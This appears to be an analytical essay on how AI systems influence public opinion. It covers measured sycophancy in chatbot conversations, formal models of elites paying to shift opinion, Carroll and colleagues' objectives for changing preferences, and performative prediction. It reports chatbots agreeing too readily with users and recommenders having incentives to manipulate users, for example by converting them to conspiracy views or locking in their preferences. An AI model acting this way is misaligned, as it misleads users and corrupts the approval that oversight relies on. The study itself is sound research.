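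Visible harm was rare. In conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret something never tell the chatbot. The potential for harm was more common and depended heavily on the subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, the category closest to politics, compared with less than 1% for software development. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude had usually agreed too readily with what users already suspected, and had seldom made things up. Most of these users were looking for agreement.

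Sharma and colleagues also looked at 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers cannot tell whether it came from a change in the models, the users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

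### What developers have changed

Developers now rely less on ratings than they did. According to Sharma and colleagues, they often add training examples generated from a written document, called a specification or constitution, that sets out how the model should behave. Human feedback is still central, commonly through a *preference model*, a scoring function that developers fit to people's choices.

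Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best. If the model favoured or selected against answers that took over the user's judgment, their share of its picks would have risen or fallen as it had more answers to choose from. The share hardly changed. The preference model did not have the bias found in raw ratings, but it would not correct a chatbot that already gave such answers.

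Training a model on a written constitution instead of user ratings also moves influence from users to the company. The company then decides how the model should handle contested questions, and its owners may have opinions about what the public ought to want.

### Buying a majority

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models mathematically how an elite, meaning the people in power, would act if they could pay to change public opinion. The elite can be selfish or public-spirited. In each period, it wants one of two policies and can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. If support is exactly half, the elite chooses the policy.

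The elite values getting its policy at *H*. Changing the level of support by *x* costs *c*(*x*). This cost is *convex*, meaning each additional convert costs more than the last, which makes sense if the elite persuades the most persuadable people first.

The last period is the easiest to work out, because the elite has no future to plan for. Let *H* = 1 and *c*(*x*) = *kx*², where *k* sets the price of persuasion and a shift of ten percentage points is *x* = 0.1. If a share *p* of the public, less than half, supports the elite's policy, its cheapest way to win is to raise support to exactly one half. This is worth doing as long as the cost is no more than the benefit:

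*k*(½ − *p*)² ≤ 1, or equivalently *p* ≥ ½ − 1/√*k*

At *k* = 25, 1/√*k* is 0.2, so the elite can win from 30% support or more. At *k* = 4, 1/√*k* is 0.5, so it can win from any starting point, though it would only break even if it started with no supporters.

| Support at the start | Cost of reaching 50% when *k* = 25 | Cost of reaching 50% when *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
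| 30% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 1.00 |

Of the hundred citizens, 40 wanted Y. At *k* = 25, an elite that also wants Y would pay 0.25 to win over ten more and then enact Y with 50 supporters. This would pass a preference-based benchmark that only rules out majority opposition, since no majority opposes the policy. On another that counts satisfied citizens, the elite would score 50, below the neutral system's 60.

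### Why a divided public is useful

When there is a future to plan for, the elite may also change opinions that already suit it. Kunievsky assumes the elite cannot be sure what it will want next, because circumstances change. Suppose it wants X today, 60% of the public agrees, and there is an even chance that it will want Y in the next period, which is the last. If it does nothing now and turns out to want Y, changing opinion then will cost it 0.25 at *k* = 25. Its expected cost is therefore 0.125.

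It could instead lower support for X to some level *q* today. Ignoring any discount for the future, its expected cost over both periods would be

25(0.6 − *q*)² + ½ × 25(*q* − 0.5)²

The cost is lowest, at 0.083, when *q* is about 0.567. The elite therefore saves a third of the cost by making its own policy less popular. This works because costs are convex, so two small shifts cost less than one large one. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in his model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, however many periods there are. A tiny push in either direction creates a majority in an evenly divided public, so the elite can steer it at little cost.

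The cost of persuasion doesn't affect the best *q* in this example, which is still 0.567 at *k* = 4. Cheaper persuasion matters because it makes larger majorities worth reducing. If 80% of the public supported X, the elite would not intervene at *k* = 25, but at *k* = 4 it would bring support down to 70%. Kunievsky's proof that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift treats the value of future periods as fixed, although cheaper persuasion would change it. His computed solutions account for this change, and in them cheaper persuasion also makes the elite intervene over a wider range of opinion.

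### Two rivals

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. An even split is now risky for whichever elite is in office, because the rival can tip it just as easily. The elite in office may prefer to push opinion just beyond the point where the rival would find it worth reversing, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". At *k* = 25, it is worthwhile for the rival to move opinion by up to 20 points, so 70% support for X is enough to deter it.

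Suppose the first elite is in office and wants X, which 60% of the public supports. Its rival governs in the next and final period, when there is an even chance that the first elite will still want X. If the first elite leaves opinion at 60%, it gets a payoff of 1 now and nothing in the next period, because the rival can enact whichever policy it likes. Raising support to 70% reduces its payoff by 0.25 but gives it a 50% chance of getting its way in the next period, for an expected total of 1.25. So it entrenches X. It would also do well on a preference-based benchmark, because 70% of citizens would be satisfied instead of 60%, even though it raised support only to constrain its rival.

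At *k* = 4, the rival can overturn anything short of unanimity. To prevent this, the first elite would have to convert all 40 opponents at a cost of 0.64. That would leave it with 0.86, which is less than it gets by doing nothing. Entrenchment works only when persuasion is expensive enough to deter the rival. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, two rivals with cheap persuasion also drive the public towards an even split. This counts against relying on competition between persuaders, as Hayek does, though Kunievsky's elites take turns rather than trying to persuade the public at the same time.

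### Citizens who never push back

The citizens in this model simply hold whatever opinion the last elite paid for. They don't talk to one another, wonder who is paying, or go back to what they used to think. A higher *k* can represent resistance that only makes persuasion more expensive. But people who discover that their government is paying to divide them may turn against it, and further spending could then reduce support, which no value of *k* can represent.

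Real people also return towards their earlier opinions after being persuaded. Most of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was gone within a month, so an elite that paid to shift public opinion a year before a vote would waste much of its money. It would do better to wait until just before the vote. Fading therefore weakens the predicted drift towards an even split, but it does not stop an elite from winning a majority when it needs one.

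The drift also depends on convex costs. If every convert cost the same, an elite that already had a majority would have no reason to pay to convert opponents in advance, because it might never need them. Software priced at a flat rate per conversation brings costs closer to that case, although stubborn people would still need more conversations. An elite with fixed aims also has little reason to divide the public. For example, a company that will always want lower taxes gains nothing from keeping voters ready to support higher ones.

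The final-period result needs fewer of these assumptions, only that money can buy support and that the support lasts until the decision. If both hold, the price of persuasion determines how large a majority must be to stop the people in power. Kunievsky offers no evidence that any government or company behaves as his elites do. An even split in his model also need not involve hostility between the two sides.

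An auditor could not detect such influence by looking for a single pattern in the polls, because different sources of influence would produce different patterns, and all of them also occur among free citizens. Flattery from chatbots trained on ratings would probably harden opinions without changing the totals. A single elite would produce close votes, while an elite worried about a rival would produce a comfortable majority.

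## Whose preferences count, those before or after the influence?

An auditor who knew exactly how AI had changed every citizen's views would still have to decide whether to judge the AI by the views they held before the change or after it. That decision can reverse the verdict. In the simulations of recommender systems described earlier, the far-sighted recommender scored highest by users' current preferences and lowest by the preferences they started with.

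The main formal treatment of this choice is the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the source of the Alice and Bob examples. They simplify the problem by assuming that designers know every preference a person might develop and what would cause it, but they still find no good general answer. Each of the eight rules they compare either rewards bad influence or forbids too much useful action.

### A model in which the standard can change

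Researchers often describe an AI system's decisions with a *Markov decision process*. It has four parts: the states *S* that the world can be in, the actions *A* open to the system, a rule *T* for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and a reward function *R* that assigns a number to every step. A *policy* *π* specifies which action to take in each situation. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the *horizon*. The reward function stays the same throughout.

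In a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the reward function can change, and the system's own actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues add a fifth part, Θ, the set of "cognitive states" the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how she rates the system's actions, including her beliefs and moods as well as her tastes. The rule for what happens next now applies to the person as well as the world:

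*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model can rate any step by the standards of any θ, including ones the person isn't in at the time. The value of a whole policy by the standards of one θ, over a horizon of *h* steps, is

*U*(*π*, θ) = E[*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, θ) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ, θ)]

where E means the expected value if the system follows *π*. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximises *U*(*π*, θ) for every θ that the person could reach. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, so this can't happen there.

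Even if a programmer treats the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, she still has to decide whether to rate today's action by the person's preferences today or by their preferences tomorrow.

The model combines beliefs with preferences, which is a weakness, and Kanwal and Tran later separated them. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief alone should not usually count as a change in what someone wants, but they combine the two because current methods for learning people's preferences cannot reliably tell them apart.

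### Bob's two opinions, in numbers

At each step, Bob's AI system either shows him conspiracy material or does nothing. Seeing the material makes him a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings of the two actions are very different in the two states.

| Who is rating | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

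Suppose the system's designers score each step by what Bob thinks at that step. If the system always shows him conspiracies, it scores −100 on the first step, while he still objects, and 100 on every later step. Its total over *h* steps is −100 + 100(*h* − 1), compared with 10*h* for doing nothing.

| Steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
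| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence pays from the third step on, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob despite his objections.

If natural Bob had objected more strongly and rated conversion at −10,000, it would take about a hundred steps to produce a net gain. But influenced Bob could then raise his own rating, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end. Adding the two Bobs' ratings together also assumes that a rating of 100 means the same to both.

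Another of their examples shows what can go wrong if it doesn't. A person originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but the influenced version rates both options 20 points higher. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so both versions of her oppose the highest-scoring policy. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness, since a system can raise its score by making people rate more generously.

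Few people think an AI system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with exactly the same ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she rates it at 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, although some would call it paternalistic. No formula that uses only the ratings can recommend both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana.

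The right answer may depend on facts that the ratings leave out, such as whether the influence worked by misleading the person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgments shift over time, comes to a similar conclusion. Developers need to know why someone's answers changed before they can decide which to follow. If the later answers reflect more thought, developers should probably follow those, but if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of her, they may do better to keep to her earlier answers.

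### Influence compared with what?

People change their minds without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs something to compare against. Carroll and colleagues use inaction. A policy influences someone if it alters the probabilities of the different paths her cognitive state could take:

P(θ₁, θ₂, … | *π*) ≠ P(θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

By this definition, a system has no influence on a citizen whose support would shift from policy X to policy Y at the same rate without it. An assistant does influence her if it keeps her supporting X when she would otherwise have moved to Y. The definition also doesn't require any purpose. A system that designers reward only for behaving as randomly as possible still influences people if its behavior changes what they want.

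The meaning of inaction isn't always clear. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and concede that this is somewhat arbitrary. Other researchers have compared a feed with a chronological one, random recommendations, or no platform at all. The choice of baseline may determine whether a system looks influential or harmless.

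The baseline for all of a society's AI systems together is a world in which none of them acts. Even if someone could estimate what citizens would want in that world, newspapers, advertisers and governments would still have shaped those preferences. Calling them "natural" accepts that influence without examining it. Leaving it unexamined is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI added, but it gives no special reason to think the baseline preferences are what citizens really want.

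### When changing people pays

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that covers Bob's case. Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite process with no randomness, in which a person has two possible reward functions. She starts with one and acquires the other only if the system takes a particular influencing action at a point it can reach. After that, she can never return to the first.

The theorem applies when the system can get a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than the best it could get by leaving her as she was. In that case, every policy that maximises her moment-by-moment ratings over a long enough horizon will change her.

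This works because the system loses only once by changing her but gains at every later step. If changing someone loses it 1,000 points and then gains it 1 point per step, the gains make up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. A feed that shows 200 items a day, with each item counting as a step, would reach that point in five days. A larger initial loss would only delay it.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers whenever the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem identifies which policies score best, but training may fail to find them, so a real system won't necessarily discover the influence that would raise its score.

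No single planning horizon removes every incentive for a system to influence its users. Shorter horizons prevent some influence. A system that plans two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, and one that plans a single step ahead can't deliberately carry out a ten-step campaign. But some influence gets results immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the feed shows her later. A system that considers only the next click will choose that headline, while one that plans further ahead will account for the readers it loses. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon might, however, let a system find ways to addict its users.

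It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the video it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. If engineers repeatedly retrain a system like this on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system built to plan for the whole session.

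### Eight rules for choosing

Since changing the horizon is not enough, designers have to decide which preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, which they call objectives.

| Objective | Idea | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Rate each step by the person as she is at that step | Favours turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final | Rate every step by the person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even over a single step |
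| Initial | Rate every step by the person as she was at the start | Can trap her in her old preferences, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | Rate each step by the preferences she would have had by then without the system | Cannot improve on those preferences, and may still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained | Use real-time ratings, but allow only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little or nothing besides inaction |
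| Myopic | Choose each action for its immediate rating | Still favours clickbait and flattery, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Rate every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and satisfying it may still change the person for the worse |
| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | Allow only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, then discard any that another allowed policy improves on for one version without being worse for the rest | Often permits nothing besides inaction |

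Developers already use some of these objectives without having chosen them. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training resembles the final objective, because human raters judge an answer after reading it, when a flattering or authoritative answer may already have influenced them.

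The initial objective seems to break the circularity, because an AI system cannot alter what people wanted before it arrived. But it can give the system a reason to stop people from changing their minds. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. The best policy is then to keep him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again despite his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year might not help, because once locked in, he will ask to stay that way.

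Lock-in can also happen to someone with harmless preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a human player in a cooking video game, and the player comes to enjoy whatever job he does. At first he cares only about delivering finished soups. Under the initial objective, the robot has a reason to stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the team, because he might come to like it and deliver fewer soups. Under the real-time objective, the robot has a reason to get him to like adding onions. A soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes adding onions has more to enjoy. The robot could block the plates until he gives up on deliveries and starts adding onions.

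Derek's case shows that the initial objective doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave people's preferences alone. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could talk him into it. He would then hate the life and rate every step of it at −10. An assistant following the initial objective would still make him a poet and keep him writing, because this is what he first wanted. An assistant following the natural-shifts objective would do the same, since Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone.

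Preferences from before AI's influence are free of that influence, but they also leave out what people have learned since. If a country judged its AI systems by the views of 1950, for example, systems that discouraged people from changing their minds about race or the role of women could score better than systems that let the debate continue.

### What people would want if they knew more

The privileged objective lets a designer use preferences that nobody has ever held, such as *idealised preferences*, which people would have if they were fully informed and reasoning well. These seem to avoid the choice between the earlier person's preferences and the later person's, since both people may be mistaken.

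Philosophers proposed versions of this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1959, Richard Brandt described an ideal observer who knows all the facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated or that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

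Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, extended the idea to all of humanity in 2004. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. A superintelligent AI would work this out and act on it. The motive, as *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains it, is that people's current wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant or self-destructive, so an AI that simply carried them out would be making a mistake.

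Idealisation works best when someone is wrong about a fact. Lonnie wants to feel better and needs information about how to do so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that informed preferences are only a partial solution, because they leave open how to help someone whose values really change. Someone may want adventure as a student and peace and quiet at 60, and be fully informed both times. More information would not settle which of the two preferences an assistant should serve.

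The extrapolation may also have no single result. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal that AI could help it discover. It holds that people have the detailed, particular moralities of their own cultures. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that cultures might agree on a great deal if their members were better informed. Nobody can test this directly, because no real person can reach the ideal state of mind.

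Judging AI by people's informed preferences raises a further problem, because AI may shape both the information they receive and their reasoning about it. Suppose an agency wants to know what Dana, whose assistant never mentioned public ownership, would think if she were well informed. The agency could brief her and ask again, but if an AI system wrote the briefing, it might also omit public ownership. If a chatbot helps her weigh the arguments, it might steer her conclusion even when every fact in the briefing is correct. The agency could instead ask a model to predict her informed opinion, but then it would be judging AI by a preference that AI had supplied.

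A defender could answer that this confuses the standard with our means of measuring it, since what Dana would want if she knew the facts doesn't depend on who estimates it or how badly. The reply is good for factual questions, such as whether public ownership would raise her bills. It is less convincing about values, because idealisation has to start from the person as she is. Yudkowsky's definition refers to the people we wish we were, and an assistant Dana has consulted for years may have helped form that wish. Even her concepts may have changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widespread use of language models changes what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, for instance by making it an ethical question whether a person or a machine wrote something.

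The agency can reduce the problem by using human experts, original documents and several unrelated AI systems. If their briefings lead Dana to different conclusions, her informed preference depends on who informs her. Agreement may mean that the evidence is clear or that the sources lean the same way.

*Position* objects that Yudkowsky's standard still depends only on what people would want. If idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception, an AI that followed the standard would deceive people. The paper proposes instead that AI systems should always meet minimum requirements, whatever people want or would want: they should be accurate, honest and competent, and follow predictable rules. Auditors can already check accuracy and competence against the outside world, without predicting what idealised people would want. However, these requirements would not settle which of two honest systems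 serves the public better, or whether a town should buy its water company.

### The hundred citizens over ten years

Carroll and colleagues think their model would adapt easily to a society by replacing one person's preferences with the combined preferences of a collective, but they leave that case open. Applying the model to the hundred citizens is therefore only an illustration.

Suppose the policy stays in force for ten years and we count the satisfied citizens in each year. In the first year, people still hold their original views, 60 for X and 40 for Y. By the second year, the converting system has produced its 65–35 majority for Y, and the entrenching system has produced its 85–15 majority for X. Without AI, the government would deliver X and opinion would stay at 60–40.

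| System | Real-time | Final | Initial | No version of the electorate worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (delivers X) | 600 | 600 | 600 | Yes |
| Converting (delivers Y) | 625 | 650 | 400 | No |
| Entrenching (delivers X) | 825 | 850 | 600 | Yes |

The real-time objective counts the converting system's unpopular first year, when it satisfies only 40 people. Over *h* years, its total is 40 + 65(*h* − 1), compared with 60*h* for the neutral system. The totals are equal after five years and the converting system leads from the sixth, just as influencing Bob came out ahead from the third step. An electorate that judged AI systems by adding up annual satisfaction over more than five years would prefer the converting system.

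The final objective leaves out even that first-year loss, because it rates the whole decade by the views people hold at the end. The initial objective penalises the converting system heavily, but still gives the entrenching system and the neutral one the same score.

For the last column, the versions of the electorate are the original 60–40 split and the two splits that the systems could produce. The converting system fails because the original electorate would be worse off with Y, which satisfies only 40 of its members instead of 60. The entrenching system passes because every version of the electorate gets the same policy as it would without AI. Bob's ratings cover the influence itself, and if we likewise counted whether citizens mind being persuaded, the original electorate could object to the entrenching system too.

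A system may also gain by making people agree. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which gives an AI system a reason to manipulate a group. Conventional theory on combining preferences offers little help because, as *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) points out, it generally assumes that past decisions don't shape what people want. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia dropped this assumption in a 2013 model, but Carroll and colleagues observe that the model's best decision rule may begin with choices that everyone dislikes, if this makes people agree later. Suppose two years of a policy that nobody wants would lead all hundred citizens to support X. The ten-year total would be 800, compared with 600 for respecting their disagreement.

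### Giving every version of a person a veto

The last of the eight objectives tries to avoid deciding which preferences are legitimate. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

*U*(*π*, θ) ≥ *U*(inaction, θ) for every θ the person could reach.

No version of the person can then complain that she would expect to do better if the system did nothing. Each version compares only her own totals, so nobody has to compare one version's ratings with another's. The system also can't justify its influence by making people rate more generously, because the person whose ratings rose by 20 points still preferred inaction.

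The rule also allows influence that every version of a person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, but all three think that staying undecided would be worst. The rule therefore allows an AI system to encourage either career, whereas a rule against all influence would leave Taylor undecided.

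Philosophers have debated a similar test for *nudges*, small changes in how options appear that steer people without forbidding anything. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied that a nudge might manipulate people into approving of it, and suggested that they should judge it beneficial both beforehand and afterwards. Carroll and colleagues extend his condition to long sequences of actions and to every version of themselves that a person could become.

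In practice, the rule often permits nothing. Each showing of conspiracy material lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so he vetoes it. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge, although she would have been glad of it an hour later. The rule protects people from influence they would regret, but it also blocks influence they would resist now and be grateful for later, which includes a good deal of education. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

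Applied to an electorate, the rule protects whatever would happen without AI. Suppose 60 of the hundred citizens want X, but without AI the government would deliver Y. A system that helped the 60 get X without changing anyone's mind should be allowed. But the rule forbids it, because another system could have produced the electorate in which 65 people want Y, and that electorate would be worse off with X. The more persuasive AI becomes, the more electorates it could produce, and each is another possible reason to forbid a change. If AI could persuade a majority of anything, every departure from the status quo would make some possible electorate worse off, so the rule would forbid them all.

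A narrower rule could count only the views that citizens actually hold before and after the system acts. In this example, 60 people want X at both times, so X would pass. The converting system in the earlier example would still fail, because the original majority would object. But the entrenching system would pass, and the rule would block a change that most people opposed at first and later had good reasons to support.

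Kanwal and Tran dispute the whole approach. They argue that inaction always satisfies the rule, so a cautious designer would often recommend it. This is not quite right, because the Pareto condition in the definition excludes inaction whenever another allowed policy improves on it, as in Taylor's case. Their prediction that cautious designers would often recommend inaction is still plausible, and the examples of Bob, Diana and Derek support it. Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often harmless, and that designers should limit how it happens instead of trying to prevent it.

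Kanwal and Tran propose several such limits. One restricts how much conflict a system may cause between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. An AI system that encouraged someone to work longer hours to support his family, until he hardly saw them, might breach it. Another, called *reflective endorsement*, restricts how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back on the whole course of events. However, she judges it by the preferences she has at the end, so the influenced preferences again decide the outcome. If Bob has become a contented conspiracy theorist whose wants, goals and values all fit together, his case satisfies both limits. Kanwal and Tran also want people's preferences to rest on sound beliefs and to be free from manipulation, and any protection for Bob would have to come from those requirements.

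## What does public approval still show, and can it be measured independently?

The rules for choosing between earlier and later preferences assume that a designer knows every preference a person might develop. A real auditor usually knows much less, and may have only one poll, taken after people have lived with the AI systems. If 65% of citizens approve of the outcome, the systems may have given people what they already wanted. Or the outcome may be self-confirming, meaning that people approve of it because the systems brought it about and would have approved of the opposite outcome too. Economists studied a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s, asking whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it.

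### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an agency forecasts that wheat will sell for $10 a bushel after the harvest. Farmers plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price to $7. If the agency had forecast $6, farmers would have planted less and the price would have been $9. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false.

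Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this was too pessimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their argument with one equation. If the agency announces *P*, the actual price is

*p* = *R*(*P*)

where *R* describes how people react. In the wheat example, *R*(*P*) = 12 − *P*/2, so a forecast of $8 leads to a price of $8. A correct public forecast is a number that *R* leaves unchanged. One always exists if *R* is continuous and bounded, meaning that the price never jumps in response to a tiny change in the forecast and always stays between fixed limits. To see why, imagine raising the forecast gradually from the lowest possible price to the highest. At the bottom, the actual price can't be below the forecast, and at the top it can't be above it, so somewhere in between the two must be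 equal.

Herbert Simon proved the same thing for election polls that year. Voters may move towards the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings conflict on how strong these effects are. Suppose 60% of voters would support a referendum proposal if nobody published a poll, and that each point above 50% in a published poll adds a quarter of a point to the proposal's vote. If a pollster publishes 60%, the proposal will win 62.5%. If he publishes 63.3%, his figure will match the result even though publishing it added 3.3 points to the vote, so a poll can be accurate and still have influenced voters.

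There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone expects a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if everyone expects it to survive, it does. Either forecast would be right, so a forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish. Similarly, if people come to like whatever an AI system promotes, its designers can't use their approval to decide what it should promote.

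A correct forecast may be hard to find even where one exists. The forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people will believe him, and Palacio-Vera points out that he may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

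### A stable system and the best one

Machine learning researchers returned to the problem in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave it a general form in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a school might predict that a pupil will drop out, give her extra help, and so keep her enrolled. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this can happen whenever a model makes predictions about people.

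Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write *D*(θ) for the data that exist once people have reacted to a model θ. They then ask how well some other model, θ′, would do on those data. Its expected error is

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ′)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on a single case *Z*. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that it produced. It is *performatively optimal* if its errors on its own data are at least as small as any other model's errors on the data which that other model would produce.

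We can apply both ideas to the hundred citizens by counting each dissatisfied citizen as an error.

| System in place | Views it produces | Dissatisfied with X | Dissatisfied with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (delivers X) | 60 want X, 40 want Y | 40 | 60 |
| Converting (delivers Y) | 35 want X, 65 want Y | 65 | 35 |
| Entrenching (delivers X) | 85 want X, 15 want Y | 15 | 85 |

All three systems are stable, because each delivers the policy that leaves fewer people dissatisfied, given the views it has produced. If an auditor asked citizens whether they would rather have the other policy, the majority would say no in every case. Only the entrenching system, with 15 dissatisfied citizens, is optimal, because optimality gives a system credit for steering people. That credit makes sense for a model that predicts heart disease, since a hospital wants to steer its patients towards better health,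 but with political preferences it rewards whichever system persuades best. So neither property can serve as an independent standard, but the distinction explains the weakness of an ordinary approval poll, which can only check stability.

Stability can be worth very little. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) describes an event whose true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average. Someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that he was an excellent forecaster with no influence on events. Yet his average squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. If he always forecast 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time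 and his error would be 0.01.

One proposal is to consult the public periodically and update AI systems to match. Each update fits the systems to the views that the last round produced, and the process stops when people no longer want a change. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that methods which search for a stable model in this way can settle on the one with the largest errors. Its examples are deliberately simple and don't show that real consultations would end badly, but they do show that we can't infer a good result just because the public has stopped asking for changes.

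### When the majority test still works

Suppose that without promotion, 45% of citizens would favour X and 55% would favour Y. Suppose also that a system promotes whichever policy it delivers. The table shows support for the delivered policy at three strengths of promotion.

| Promotion adds | Support for X, if the system delivers X | Support for Y, if the system delivers Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 45% | 55% |
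| 3 points | 48% | 58% |
| 10 points | 55% | 65% |

If promotion adds 10 points, the system wins a majority whichever policy it delivers, so an auditor can't tell from the poll which policy people would have wanted without the promotion. If promotion adds only 3 points, X falls short of a majority and Y gets one, so the test gives the right answer.

Suppose *s* percent of citizens, less than half, would favour a policy without promotion, and promotion adds *d* percentage points. The policy wins a majority if *s* + *d* is more than 50, so the majority test rejects an unpopular policy only when promotion adds no more than 50 − *s* points, which here is 5. Winning a majority is easier for a persuader than outscoring a neutral system. In the 60–40 society of a hundred citizens, the converting system had to move 21 people to outscore the neutral one, but moving 11 would have given Y a majority.

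The measured effects of AI systems are large enough to matter on close questions and mostly too small to matter on lopsided ones. Switching on X's feed algorithm moved some answers by five to seven percentage points among the users who switched. If everyone in a country had the same exposure and reaction, a majority would be uninformative on questions closer than about 55–45. If only one adult in five did, the national shift would be about one point, and only majorities narrower than about 51–49 would be uninformative. Neither shift would overturn a 70–30 split. To do that, a persuader might have to hold a long, one-sided conversation with a large part of the public shortly before the vote. If small influences build up over years of use, the range of affected questions is wider than these estimates.

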